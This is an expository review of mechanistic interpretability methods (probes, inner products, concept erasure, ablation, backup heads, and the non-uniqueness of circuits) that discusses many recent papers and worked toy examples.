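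Low overlap is a sign of accuracy only if the true directions are nearly at right angles to each other. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give one reason to expect this. They consider linear classifiers trained on only some combinations of concepts, such as a cat on a person but never a person on a cat. For these classifiers to work on every combination and give the same probabilities whichever permitted subset they were trained on, the embedding must be a sum of one part per concept, with the parts for different concepts at right angles. This requirement is idealised, and Uselis and colleagues found only partial structure of this kind in three families of real image models.

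### Angles depend on the inner product

We may learn little from the angle between a read direction and a write direction, even with perfect estimates of both, because rescaling a unit can change the angle without changing the network's function. If we scale up the second unit in the running example by a factor of 10, the mean difference stays at (1, 0) but the ideal probe becomes (1, −0.1), and the angle drops from 45 degrees to about 6.

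If an invertible matrix A changes every activation from h to Ah, a write direction v becomes Av. A read direction w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw, which keeps the reading w·h the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, proved that no non-zero rule for turning read directions into write directions respects all such changes. For a linear rule T, this follows from doubling every activation, which doubles write directions and halves read directions. T would need to satisfy T(w/2) = 2T(w), but linearity makes T(w/2) equal to T(w)/2, so T(w) must be 0.

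An inner product supplies the missing rule. It multiplies two vectors u and v to get a number, uᵀMv for some suitable matrix M, and it determines all lengths and angles. Cosine similarity normally uses the ordinary dot product, where M is the identity matrix, so it depends on that choice of M. Yao and colleagues object that researchers compare probe weights with steering vectors by cosine only because computers store both as lists of the same length.

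Yao and colleagues accept that training produced particular weights and that the angles in the resulting network are facts about it. They add that anyone who attributes the angles to something more general than that one network has to show that they recur when training is repeated, which researchers rarely do.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to choose an inner product on the basis of meaning. Their theory covers the last step of a language model, in which the model compares its final activation λ with a vector γ for each word and gives the word a probability proportional to e^(λ·γ). Changing every γ to Aγ and every λ to (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves all the probabilities as they were. Since the training objective depends only on those probabilities, it does not pick out an inner product.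 (This is a practical possibility as well. Many models multiply each coordinate by a learned factor just before this step, so doubling one factor and halving the matching entry of every word vector changes no output.)

Park and colleagues start from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". If "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" point the same way, that shared direction measures the male–female concept in λ, so it is a read direction. Adding the corresponding write direction to λ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting unrelated choices, such as the one between English and French.

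They add the principle that concepts which can vary independently should be at right angles. Male–female and English–French can vary independently, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English–French and English–Russian cannot. They call an inner product that puts independent concepts at right angles causal, and they proved that, given enough such concepts, it converts each concept's read direction into its write direction.

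To find an inner product that puts unrelated concepts at right angles, Park and colleagues assume that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, being French is almost independent of being male or female. This assumption yields M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the word vectors, but only after an arbitrary choice. An inner product in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 + d free numbers, and the right angles fix d(d − 1)/2 of them. Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for setting the other d, and they use the simplest values.

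In Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, the vectors for most pairs of 27 concepts were nearly at right angles under this inner product. Adding the converted male–female vector to the final activation for "Long live the" made "queen" more probable than "king". Such additions did not change the relative probability of "king" and "King".

The right angles are weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reply to this line of work, shows that the same transformation makes almost everything nearly orthogonal. In its tests on a follow-up to the original paper, this held for opposites such as joy and sadness, and for nonsense categories with members like "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". Even random, untrained word vectors gave the same result, partly because random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 1/√d, or 0.02 for d = 2,048. The objection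 does not affect the result with "queen", which shows that the converted vector works as a write direction.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, 2026) tested whether the causal inner product helps transfer a concept direction from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, they compared the real covariance matrix with fake ones that had the same eigenvalues (the amounts of variance along its main axes) but random axes. The real matrix beat ordinary alignment in 50.3% of cases and the fakes did so in 51.0%, so the specific axes gave no measurable benefit. Park and colleagues did not propose this application, and the negative result does not contradict their single-language results.

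Another finding by Acharya and colleagues fits the theory better. Differences between word vectors lay mostly along the high-variance axes of the covariance matrix, while differences between mean activations tended to lie along the low-variance axes. Multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ shifts a vector towards the low-variance axes, though other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. The theory also covers only the final layer, and most localisations concern earlier layers.

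### Removing every predictive direction

Because one probe can miss part of a concept, iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, projects out its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats until no probe does better than guessing.

In the two-unit example, INLP first removes (1, −1), which leaves c/2 + n in both units. The next probe finds (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves both units at zero, so INLP has deleted the noise along with the concept. INLP takes two rounds here even though the concept changes the activation only along (1, 0), so the number of rounds doesn't reliably show how many places the network stores a concept in.

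*LEACE* (2023) shows that a linear probe can't beat a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. One direction of the proof uses the fact that replacing every activation with its class mean cannot increase a linear probe's average loss, for any convex loss, such as logistic loss. If the class means are equal, the probe receives the same input every time after this replacement, so it can't beat a constant guess. Its loss on the original activations is at least as high, so it can't beat a constant guess there either.

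A linear map therefore erases the concept exactly when it sends the differences between the class means to zero. In the example, any matrix that sends (1, 0) to zero does this, and there are infinitely many. Least-squares concept erasure, the method the paper is named after, uses the one that changes the activations least on average. Here it subtracts h₁ − h₂ from the first unit, leaving (n, n). It measures the concept along the read direction (1, −1) and removes it along the write direction (1, 0), which leaves the noise unchanged. The same map makes the smallest change under *every* inner product, so the dispute over inner products does not affect it.

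The paper compared the two methods at removing part-of-speech information (18 categories, such as noun and verb) from BERT's representations. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common category.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors, so a nonlinear one may still recover the concept. For example, a unit might be 0 when a concept is absent and either +1 or −1, with equal probability, when it is present. Both class means are 0, so LEACE would change nothing, but squaring the unit's value would reveal the concept, and a network's nonlinear layers can do something similar. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that the guarantee holds for the data used to fit the eraser but may not hold for new data. The guarantee also covers only the edited activations, so a later layer may recompute the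 concept from other tokens.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which Belinkov's review discusses, test for this. In the control task for parts of speech, the researcher gives each word a fixed random label, so "dog" might always be category 3. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised the label for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that gets 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of 5 percentage points, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the network encodes parts of speech.

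High selectivity makes it more credible that the information is present, but it does not distinguish between (1, −1) and (1, 0) or show that the network uses either.

A failed probe is not conclusive either. Acharya and colleagues trained logistic probes that were almost perfect on a Llama model and a Qwen model, but probes trained the same way on Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters performed at chance for 25 of 27 concepts. They attribute this to the probes' raw, uncentred inputs. Directions from a separately trained dictionary for the same Gemma model showed the usual pattern.

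To test whether a model uses a concept, a researcher can erase the concept and see whether the model gets worse. *LEACE* did this for parts of speech, one layer of BERT at a time. The damage was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. With INLP it was greatest at layer 6, but INLP had removed hundreds of dimensions that may have served other purposes. Linear probes read parts of speech best at earlier layers. So the layer where a probe is most accurate need not be the layer where removal does the most harm, and the latter depends on how one removes the concept. A simpler explanation for the result at layer 11 is that a late removal leaves the network few layers in which to rebuild what it lost.

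Erasing the concept at the input of every layer avoids this problem. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, doing this with LEACE raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on something that linear probes for parts of speech detect. How much it relies on this is much less certain, because another eraser, which can also achieve complete linear erasure but ignores correlations between units, raised the error to 3.24, an increase about two and a half times as large.

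### Directions that change from layer to layer

A concept may have a different direction at each layer, so it may have no single direction even when every estimate is good. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measured this for 17 concepts, such as sentiment, negation and deception, in 29 language models. The direction at each layer was the difference between the mean activations of two groups of sentences, taken from 250 pairs for most concepts. Henry divided each model's depth into zones, each around a layer where the two groups were especially well separated, and compared the directions at the start and end of each zone. Their mean cosine was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees.

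To estimate the noise, Henry split the sentence pairs in half, computed a direction from each half at the layer with the best separation, and compared the two. In seven models the cosine averaged 0.970, so sampling error at that layer was small, though in Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters the cosine was only 0.760. But the estimate is least noisy at that layer. Henry did not measure the noise at the start of the zones and acknowledges that it is probably higher there.

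If the true direction never changed and the errors at different layers were independent, noise alone could produce a cosine of 0.285 only if two half-sample estimates at the start of a zone had a cosine below about 0.1. That seems too low for most layers, though it is more plausible for the very earliest ones, where Henry describes the direction as undefined or noisy. Some of the change is probably real, but 73 degrees may well overstate it.

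The figure also depends on where the zones begin and end, since more change can accumulate over a longer zone. The largest change between two neighbouring layers barely depends on zone length. It averaged 0.38 (a cosine of 0.62) on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a right angle.

Yao and colleagues warn that comparing directions at different layers assumes the layers share coordinates. This assumption is reasonable for the residual stream, which all layers share, but not for the internal coordinates of two different attention heads.

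Henry then tried to find the best layer from which to take a direction. In 69.2% of 493 concept-model combinations, removing the direction just after each zone, where it seemed to have settled, suppressed the concept at the model's output more than removing it at the layer of best separation. But the settled direction always came from that layer or a later one. Against control layers at matched depth, the success rate fell to 53.3%, indistinguishable from chance.

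## Ablation: redundant parts and misleading removals

A probe can find a concept that the network never uses, so researchers also remove a candidate location and see whether the behaviour breaks. But the result also depends on which other parts do the same job and on which value replaces the removed activation.

Suppose units A and B each hold 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and the network outputs their maximum, their minimum or their sum. For an input that contains the concept, setting units to 0 gives these outputs:

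| Units left in place | Maximum | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the output is the maximum, removing either unit changes nothing, because the other is sufficient on its own. If it is the minimum, removing either unit destroys the behaviour, because both are needed. A probe would score perfectly on both units in every column. But someone who ablates one unit at a time and looks for damage would locate the concept in neither unit of the maximum network and in both units of the minimum network.

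Ablating a single unit tests only whether that unit is necessary while all the others stay in place. To test whether it is sufficient, one has to ablate every unit and then restore that one alone. With 20 units, running both tests on each unit covers only 40 of the roughly one million combinations of ablated and intact units.

The effect of changing a unit also depends on the direction of the change. When the concept is absent, both units hold 0, and setting A to 1 raises the maximum to 1 but leaves the minimum at 0. A unit in the maximum network can therefore seem useless when a researcher removes the concept from it, even though adding the concept to that unit alone changes the output.

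Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates. They proved that removal tests find all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates, while restoration tests find all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates but not of AND gates. Most automated searches for circuits use removal. Such a search can discard one input of an OR gate without any loss but must then keep the other, so the location it reports depends on the order in which it tests the inputs.

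In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of search and compared the results. The inputs to an OR gate came almost exclusively from attention heads with the same function, while those to an AND gate typically came from heads with different functions. (This sorting works only if both searches keep similar numbers of connections. Otherwise some ADDER inputs end up in the wrong group.)

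### The indirect object task and its backup heads

The best-known case of redundancy in a language model comes from the indirect object identification task. The model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers score it by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary", where a logit is the model's raw score for a token before conversion to a probability. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

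"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers, and the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the right name. They picked the eight with the strongest direct influence and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers. Two had attended to both names equally, and the other two had favoured the subject, which is the wrong answer. So the eight backups are not all spare copies of the same part.

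*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) relates this to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Two causes overdetermine an effect if both operate and each would have been enough, as in the maximum network. One cause preempts another if it produces the effect and the other would have done so in its absence. In both cases, the effect would still occur without one operating cause, which wrongly suggests that the cause played no part. The cases differ for localisation because an overdetermined concept already operates in two places, while a preempted backup may do nothing until something else fails.

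### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on other factual prompts, then measured how much each later layer directly raised or lowered the logit of the model's top answer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

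Only the change in the attention layer suggests that another part has taken over the job. Suppose one layer adds 3 to an answer's score and a later layer subtracts 3 in response. Removing the first layer leaves the total at 0, because the later layer then subtracts nothing. The ablation looks harmless even though no other part has taken over the removed layer's job.

Normalisation can also hide damage. Suppose an answer's score is the first coordinate of the residual stream divided by the stream's length. One head adds (1, 4) and the rest of the model adds (2, 0), so the stream is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the score is 3/5 = 0.6. Removing the head leaves (2, 0) and raises the score to 2/2 = 1, even though the head supported the answer by adding 1 to the first coordinate.

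Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attribute possibly 30% of the compensation they measured to this rescaling. They ablated individual heads on ordinary text, across several model families, and found that compensation was common but incomplete. It varied so much from token to token that they doubted it had a single explanation.

### Compensation that was there all along

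*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of this compensation is normal behaviour between neighbouring layers rather than a reaction to damage. In undisturbed models from five of seven families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one had written to the residual stream, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the two contributions. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more. Removing it made the next layer write in the missing direction instead, most strongly in the early layers. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

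Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested the idea on smaller parts. Four language models judged statements as true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two core neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the value of these neurons in steps, from their value on the actual statement to their value on its partner. At each step they measured the contribution of 81 later units (neurons and other weight-defined directions).

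Of the 81 units, 68 changed steadily with the core signal, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure would stay flat and then jump. Of those 68, 52 changed in the opposite direction to the core signal. They had been counteracting the core neurons in the intact model, and ablation reduced this opposition. Straight lines fitted to three of the steps predicted two intermediate ones with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. In GPT-2's indirect object task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also changed steadily with the core signal, and all seven opposed it in the same way.

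The proportion of counterweights may differ in other tasks, because Ahmad and colleagues considered only units whose weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They also acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well as a line. Still, the steady response is hard to reconcile with a backup component that stays inactive until another part fails. In this task, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect Ahmad and colleagues checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate.

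### What replaces a removed activation

Every ablation replaces an activation with another value, because the network needs some value there to run. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into its average over a reference set of inputs and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resampling inserts the activation from another input, so it replaces one deviation with another.

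Suppose a unit holds 11 when a concept is present and 9 when it is absent, equally often, and the next step subtracts 10. Its output is normally +1 or −1. For an input that contains the concept:

| Replacement | Unit's new value | Output (normally +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from an input with the concept | 11 | +1 |
| Resampled from an input without it | 9 | −1 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 |

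Here, zero ablation gives the next step a signal for the concept's absence ten times as strong as any it normally gets, rather than a neutral one. Ahmad and colleagues use the same scale to compare ablations, measuring how far a replacement value lies from the midpoint between the two natural values, in units of half the gap between them. Under zero ablation, the researcher does not choose this distance, because it depends on the unit and the input.

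Mean ablation may set a unit to a value it never takes, and resampling ablation can give it a value that carries false information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls the resulting harm spoofing and proposes replacing a part with whichever constant gives the lowest error. Like the other replacement values, this constant carries no information about the input, so any extra error they cause must come from spoofing.

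The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in grammatical accuracy under the two methods. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models whose average activations were close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often were not. This matters because much of the work on redundancy uses GPT-2. Wang and colleagues had earlier found zero ablation noisy in GPT-2 and used mean ablation instead.

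They also averaged over sentences with the same grammar as the task sentences but three different names. If they had used the task sentences themselves, the replacement would have kept everything those sentences share, including the fact that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task.

The choice of ablation method can also matter more when a researcher keeps a circuit and ablates everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the three methods agreed to within seven percentage points when they removed the parts that supported a prediction. With only those parts kept, the prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation and in 3% under resampling. The paper attributes this gap to zero ablation also removing the components that oppose the prediction. Zero ablation can therefore make a circuit look more sufficient than it is.

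### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Yavuz's experiments, introduced at the start, show how much the choice of replacement can change a conclusion. In the capital-city task, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two cities. Yavuz selected 12 neurons mainly for their effect under zero ablation, then measured all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of them.

Three results besides the 27% drop under zero ablation suggested that the location was real. The neurons' effects were almost exactly additive, and the ranking of the subsets hardly changed when Yavuz rephrased the questions. Ablating the same group also cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

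Yet replacing the neurons with their values from other capital questions, or with the average of those values, changed the margin by about 1% or less. Their activations typically differed by 0.12 from their average on the other questions, while their typical size was 2.53. Setting them to zero therefore moved them about 21 times as far as changing the question did. (Resampling from capital questions can't rule out that the neurons represent something all these questions share, such as the answer format.)

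In the two-step riddles, by contrast, patching 12 neurons often made the middle step (Simba, in the *Lion King* riddle) score higher than the right answer, which patching random neurons never did. This happened in 10 of 11 riddles for both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and in 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B.

The full group was rarely needed. The smallest subset that flipped the preference had one to eight neurons, depending on the riddle and the model. Often, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it, though this was less frequent in Qwen than in the other two models.

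Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose removing each of the 12 neurons lowers the right answer's margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, removing any four flips the preference, and the 12 neurons can be split into three separate sets of four. If the margin is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must share at least two. In general, if the effects add up and all point the same way, two separate subsets can each flip the preference only if the full group's effect is more than twice the margin. The full group's median effect was 1.5 times the margin in Qwen, 1.9 times in Llama and 1.8 times in Gemma, which fits with Qwen having the fewest separate subsets.

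By the same arithmetic, separate subsets should be more common when the margin is small, and they were. This link is only exploratory, and the 28 cases are not independent because the three models share many of the riddles.

Part of the patching effect was simply disruption. Copying the same neurons' values from an unrelated riddle also lowered the margin, by a median of 85% to 92%, so the neurons do not simply hold the middle step. Yavuz identified the separate subsets by comparing two logits and did not check what text the model would then write.

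The study is small, with models of at most 1.7 billion parameters and no more than 11 riddles per model. It intervened only at the last token and used one random group per question as a control. In the riddles, rounding could shift results by up to 0.5 logits. The study also selected neurons largely for their individual effects, which could miss both units in the maximum network.

### Distinguishing shared concepts from bad replacements

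If zeroing a part breaks a behaviour but resampling it from well-matched inputs does not, the damage came from the replacement value. The capital-city neurons are an example.

An ablation that leaves the output unchanged is harder to interpret, because the removed unit may be either redundant or unused. Suppose units A and B have activations of 1 and 0.9 when a concept is present, and the network outputs the larger of the two. A third unit, N, also has an activation of 0.9 but connects to nothing. Removing or slightly changing either B or N leaves the output at 1. But if A is removed first, removing B lowers the output from 0.9 to 0, while removing N still has no effect.

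*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that measurements of single units in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. The paper's method removes a known part and ranks the others by how much their own ablation effects grow. In GPT-2's indirect object task, removing the three name mover heads produced a ranking that placed a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage reduced the figure to 40%, below chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

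Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Removing the name movers raised the backups' direct contribution to the margin from 0.57 to 1.68, and holding the backups at their original outputs reduced the margin by another 0.57. This is good evidence that several heads can supply the right name. It is also compatible with Ahmad and colleagues' account, because a head that can supply the name may still contribute less while other heads are supplying it. Gong and colleagues found that the response grew as they removed more name movers, so the backups seem to be released gradually rather than switched on all at once.

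The evidence that the method finds backups elsewhere is weaker. Its ranking agreed with a direct measurement of compensation in 11 of 12 tests across four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it selected completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they beat similar heads from the same model, a stronger control, in only five.

Yavuz's riddles fall between these cases. The replacement values came from real runs and depended on the riddle, so bad values cannot account for the whole effect. But additive effects from disjoint subsets do not show that the model holds several copies of the middle step. Showing that would require stronger evidence, such as finding that each subset carries the middle step into the model's later reasoning and does more than push one logit above another.

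## Many circuits for one behaviour

Yavuz tested every subset of twelve neurons, but had to choose the twelve first. Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logic gates, so they could test every possible candidate for each of their four questions about circuits and algorithms without first narrowing the search.

### Counting the explanations of an XOR network

An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues took one network that had learned XOR and tested the possible combinations of its neurons and connections, running each without the rest of the network. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without errors.

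They then tried to interpret each circuit as a diagram of logic gates. Each neuron's activations had to stand for true or false, and each neuron had to compute some gate from the neurons feeding into it, consistently for every input. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs in total.

For the opposite strategy, Méloux and colleagues started with two candidate algorithms for XOR. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 when the first is true and the second is false. The other computes "A without B" and "B without A", and outputs 1 when either is true. These are different algorithms because when both inputs are 1, both intermediate results are true in the first algorithm and false in the second. A mapping assigns each intermediate result to a group of neurons, and it counted as perfect if its IIA was exactly 1. They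 found 159 perfect mappings for the two candidates, counting only minimal ones, which include no unneeded neurons.

As the hidden layers grew wider, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts from algorithms. Networks trained on several tasks together had fewer explanations. The problem also appeared beyond logic gates, with 3,209 circuits passing in part of a network that classifies handwritten digits.

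### How many of them are real rivals?

The counts overstate how many different explanations there are. For example, if one neuron computes "A without B" and another computes "B without A", their outputs are never both true, so one can call the neuron that combines them an OR gate or an XOR gate with equal justification. Nine independent choices like this would give 2⁹ = 512 interpretations of one circuit, but most people would regard many of those as the same account in different words.

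XOR is also an easy test to pass. There are only 16 functions from its four possible inputs to 0 or 1, so a circuit that computed one of them at random would compute XOR one time in 16. The number of candidate circuits also grows rapidly with width. In a network with two inputs, two hidden layers and one output, widening each hidden layer from two neurons to four raises the number of connections from 10 to 28, and the number of subsets of those connections from about a thousand to 268 million. The number of perfect circuits can therefore rise even while the share of candidates that are perfect falls.

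Circuits can also differ by padding. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four notions of a minimal circuit with a toy network that combines five intermediate values by XOR, some of which cancel out. Suppose such a network has to output its second input, x₂, and that

- v₁ = x₂,
- v₂ and v₃ both equal x₁,
- v₄ and v₅ both equal x₁ XOR x₂.

The full network outputs v₁ XOR v₂ XOR v₃ XOR v₄ XOR v₅. The copies cancel in pairs, which leaves x₂. Of the 32 possible circuits, eight are perfect:

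| Perfect circuits | How many | How they get x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ alone | 1 | Directly |
| v₁ with one or both cancelling pairs | 3 | Directly, with padding |
| One of v₂ and v₃, with one of v₄ and v₅ | 4 | By cancelling x₁ |

The eight circuits use only two methods, because the three padded circuits add nothing to v₁ and the four in the last row differ only in which copy they use. Nobody has published a breakdown like this for the 85 circuits, which could use a few methods or dozens.

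The two methods in the toy network still disagree about where x₂ is, since one locates it in v₁ and the other finds that no single part holds it. This disagreement is hard to dismiss as duplication, and so are the pairs of different algorithms that passed in the XOR network.

### Running a circuit alone

All these circuits passed a test run without the rest of the network. In the toy network, v₁ alone reproduces the output perfectly. But flipping v₂ in the full network also flips the output, which we could not predict from the circuit that contains only v₁. The parts outside the circuit have no net effect only while they cancel out.

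A series of posts called "Which Circuit is it?" tried stricter tests on a trained XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons. In the post *poking and editing the circuits*, several circuits matched the full network's outputs equally well. When neurons inside the circuits were set to values in their normal range, one of the top two circuits tracked the changes in the full network slightly more closely than the other. Changing neurons outside the circuits had little effect within the normal range, but pushing them far beyond it made every circuit stop matching the full network.

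How much that last result counts against the circuits is debatable. A network never produces such values by itself, and unnatural values can be misleading, as they were with the capital-city neurons. But the original test, deleting everything outside a circuit, often sets the deleted parts to unnatural values too. Anyone who rejects the extreme interventions for that reason should also have doubts about the original test.

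The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats the circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment, and patches each with values from another input. This gives four questions:

- Does the circuit restore the right output in a corrupted environment?
- Does corrupting the circuit destroy the output in a clean environment?
- Can a clean environment restore the output with a corrupted circuit?
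- Does corrupting the environment disturb a clean circuit?

Several circuits got perfect scores on the questions researchers usually ask, which are about the circuit itself. Their scores differed on the questions about the environment, and the same set of neurons scored highest on both. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one network with four hidden neurons. Several ways of connecting those neurons also still had identical scores.

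### Choosing the sparsest circuit

The obvious tie-breaker is to prefer the circuit with the fewest parts. This works in the toy network, where v₁ is the only perfect circuit of size one. But a search that starts with all five parts and removes one at a time does not find v₁. It stops immediately, because removing any single part makes the output wrong. It would have to remove v₂ and v₃ together.

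Sparsity also fails to single out one circuit when several tie for smallest, as in the "A or B" network introduced at the start. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that in the enumeration experiments, many incompatible circuits remained after selecting for both accuracy and minimality. If a network holds a concept in two places, the smallest circuit leaves one of them out, so it is a bad guide for deleting the concept.

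One could instead train the network itself to be sparse, which might reduce the number of circuits that pass. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (ICLR 2026) tested this with small networks on Boolean tasks. Methods that induce sparsity, such as penalising the absolute size of the weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Width mattered more, as in the earlier experiments, and so did the task. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to a single causal pathway while the number of redundant circuits grew.

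That fits with the lower counts Méloux and colleagues found when a network learned several tasks, since a network with a lot to compute has few spare components. It also suggests that many of the extra circuits found on easy tasks are the same pathway with unnecessary components added, which is the least troubling kind of non-uniqueness.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run a circuit search repeatedly and check whether it finds the same circuit each time. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, after which it should produce the target. The words' meanings don't matter, so the researchers could vary how common the words were without changing the task.

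They used four frequency bands and a mixture, five Pythia models, and three fresh sets of prompts per condition, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, tests the connections (edges) between attention heads and MLPs one at a time. It replaces an edge's value with its value from a prompt without the repetition, and deletes the edge if the output hardly changes.

The searches succeeded by the usual standards. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy when it ran alone, and removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less. But the circuits differed considerably. The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.366 for circuits from different frequency bands and only 0.385 for circuits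 from the same band, which means that two same-band circuits of equal size share about 56% of their edges. Frequency made a small, statistically reliable difference, but changing the prompts within a band was enough to produce most of the variation.

These differences had almost no effect on performance. A circuit from one set of prompts was 0.990 to 1.017 times as accurate on another set from the same band.

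Bayat Makou and colleagues also examined the edges that appeared in only one condition, which might be specialised for rare or common words. In the largest model, the core of edges shared by all five conditions had only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding the edges specific to one frequency band raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. The band-specific edges were useless without the core, and only 1–2% of them appeared in all three searches for their band.

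So the core is not sufficient on its own, but many different sets of edges can complete it. We would expect this from the OR gates in the previous section, where a search can drop either input but not both, and small differences between prompts determine which one it drops.

A coarser localisation is much more reliable. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuits. In the largest model, the core included all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of copying, so a claim about which heads do the copying is much safer than a claim about which connections do.

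(The more common way of testing circuits hides all this. It keeps every outgoing connection of any component that contributes at least one edge, which smuggles unselected edges back in. In the largest model it raised the core's accuracy by 85 percentage points.)

The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rare words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits kept 3.2% of all edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common words. The asymmetry did not appear in a second task, subject–verb agreement, although the circuits there also differed in structure and transferred broadly.

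Most of the evidence also comes from one kind of ablation. In a test that replaced deleted edges with average values instead, the band-specific edges in the largest model added 14 points on their own band and 9 on the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test was poor because the core's accuracy had collapsed to nearly zero. A control experiment gives better reason to trust the overall result. In small transformers trained to follow two different rules depending on a cue, the same procedure detected that the circuits computed different things.

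### Changing the analysis instead of the prompts

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept their main settings fixed for each model, but other researchers choose different ones. In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six ways in which ablation experiments vary, and retested three published circuits. The measured quality of each circuit depended heavily on these variations. With a more precise method, the circuit for the indirect object task looked much less faithful to the model than originally reported.

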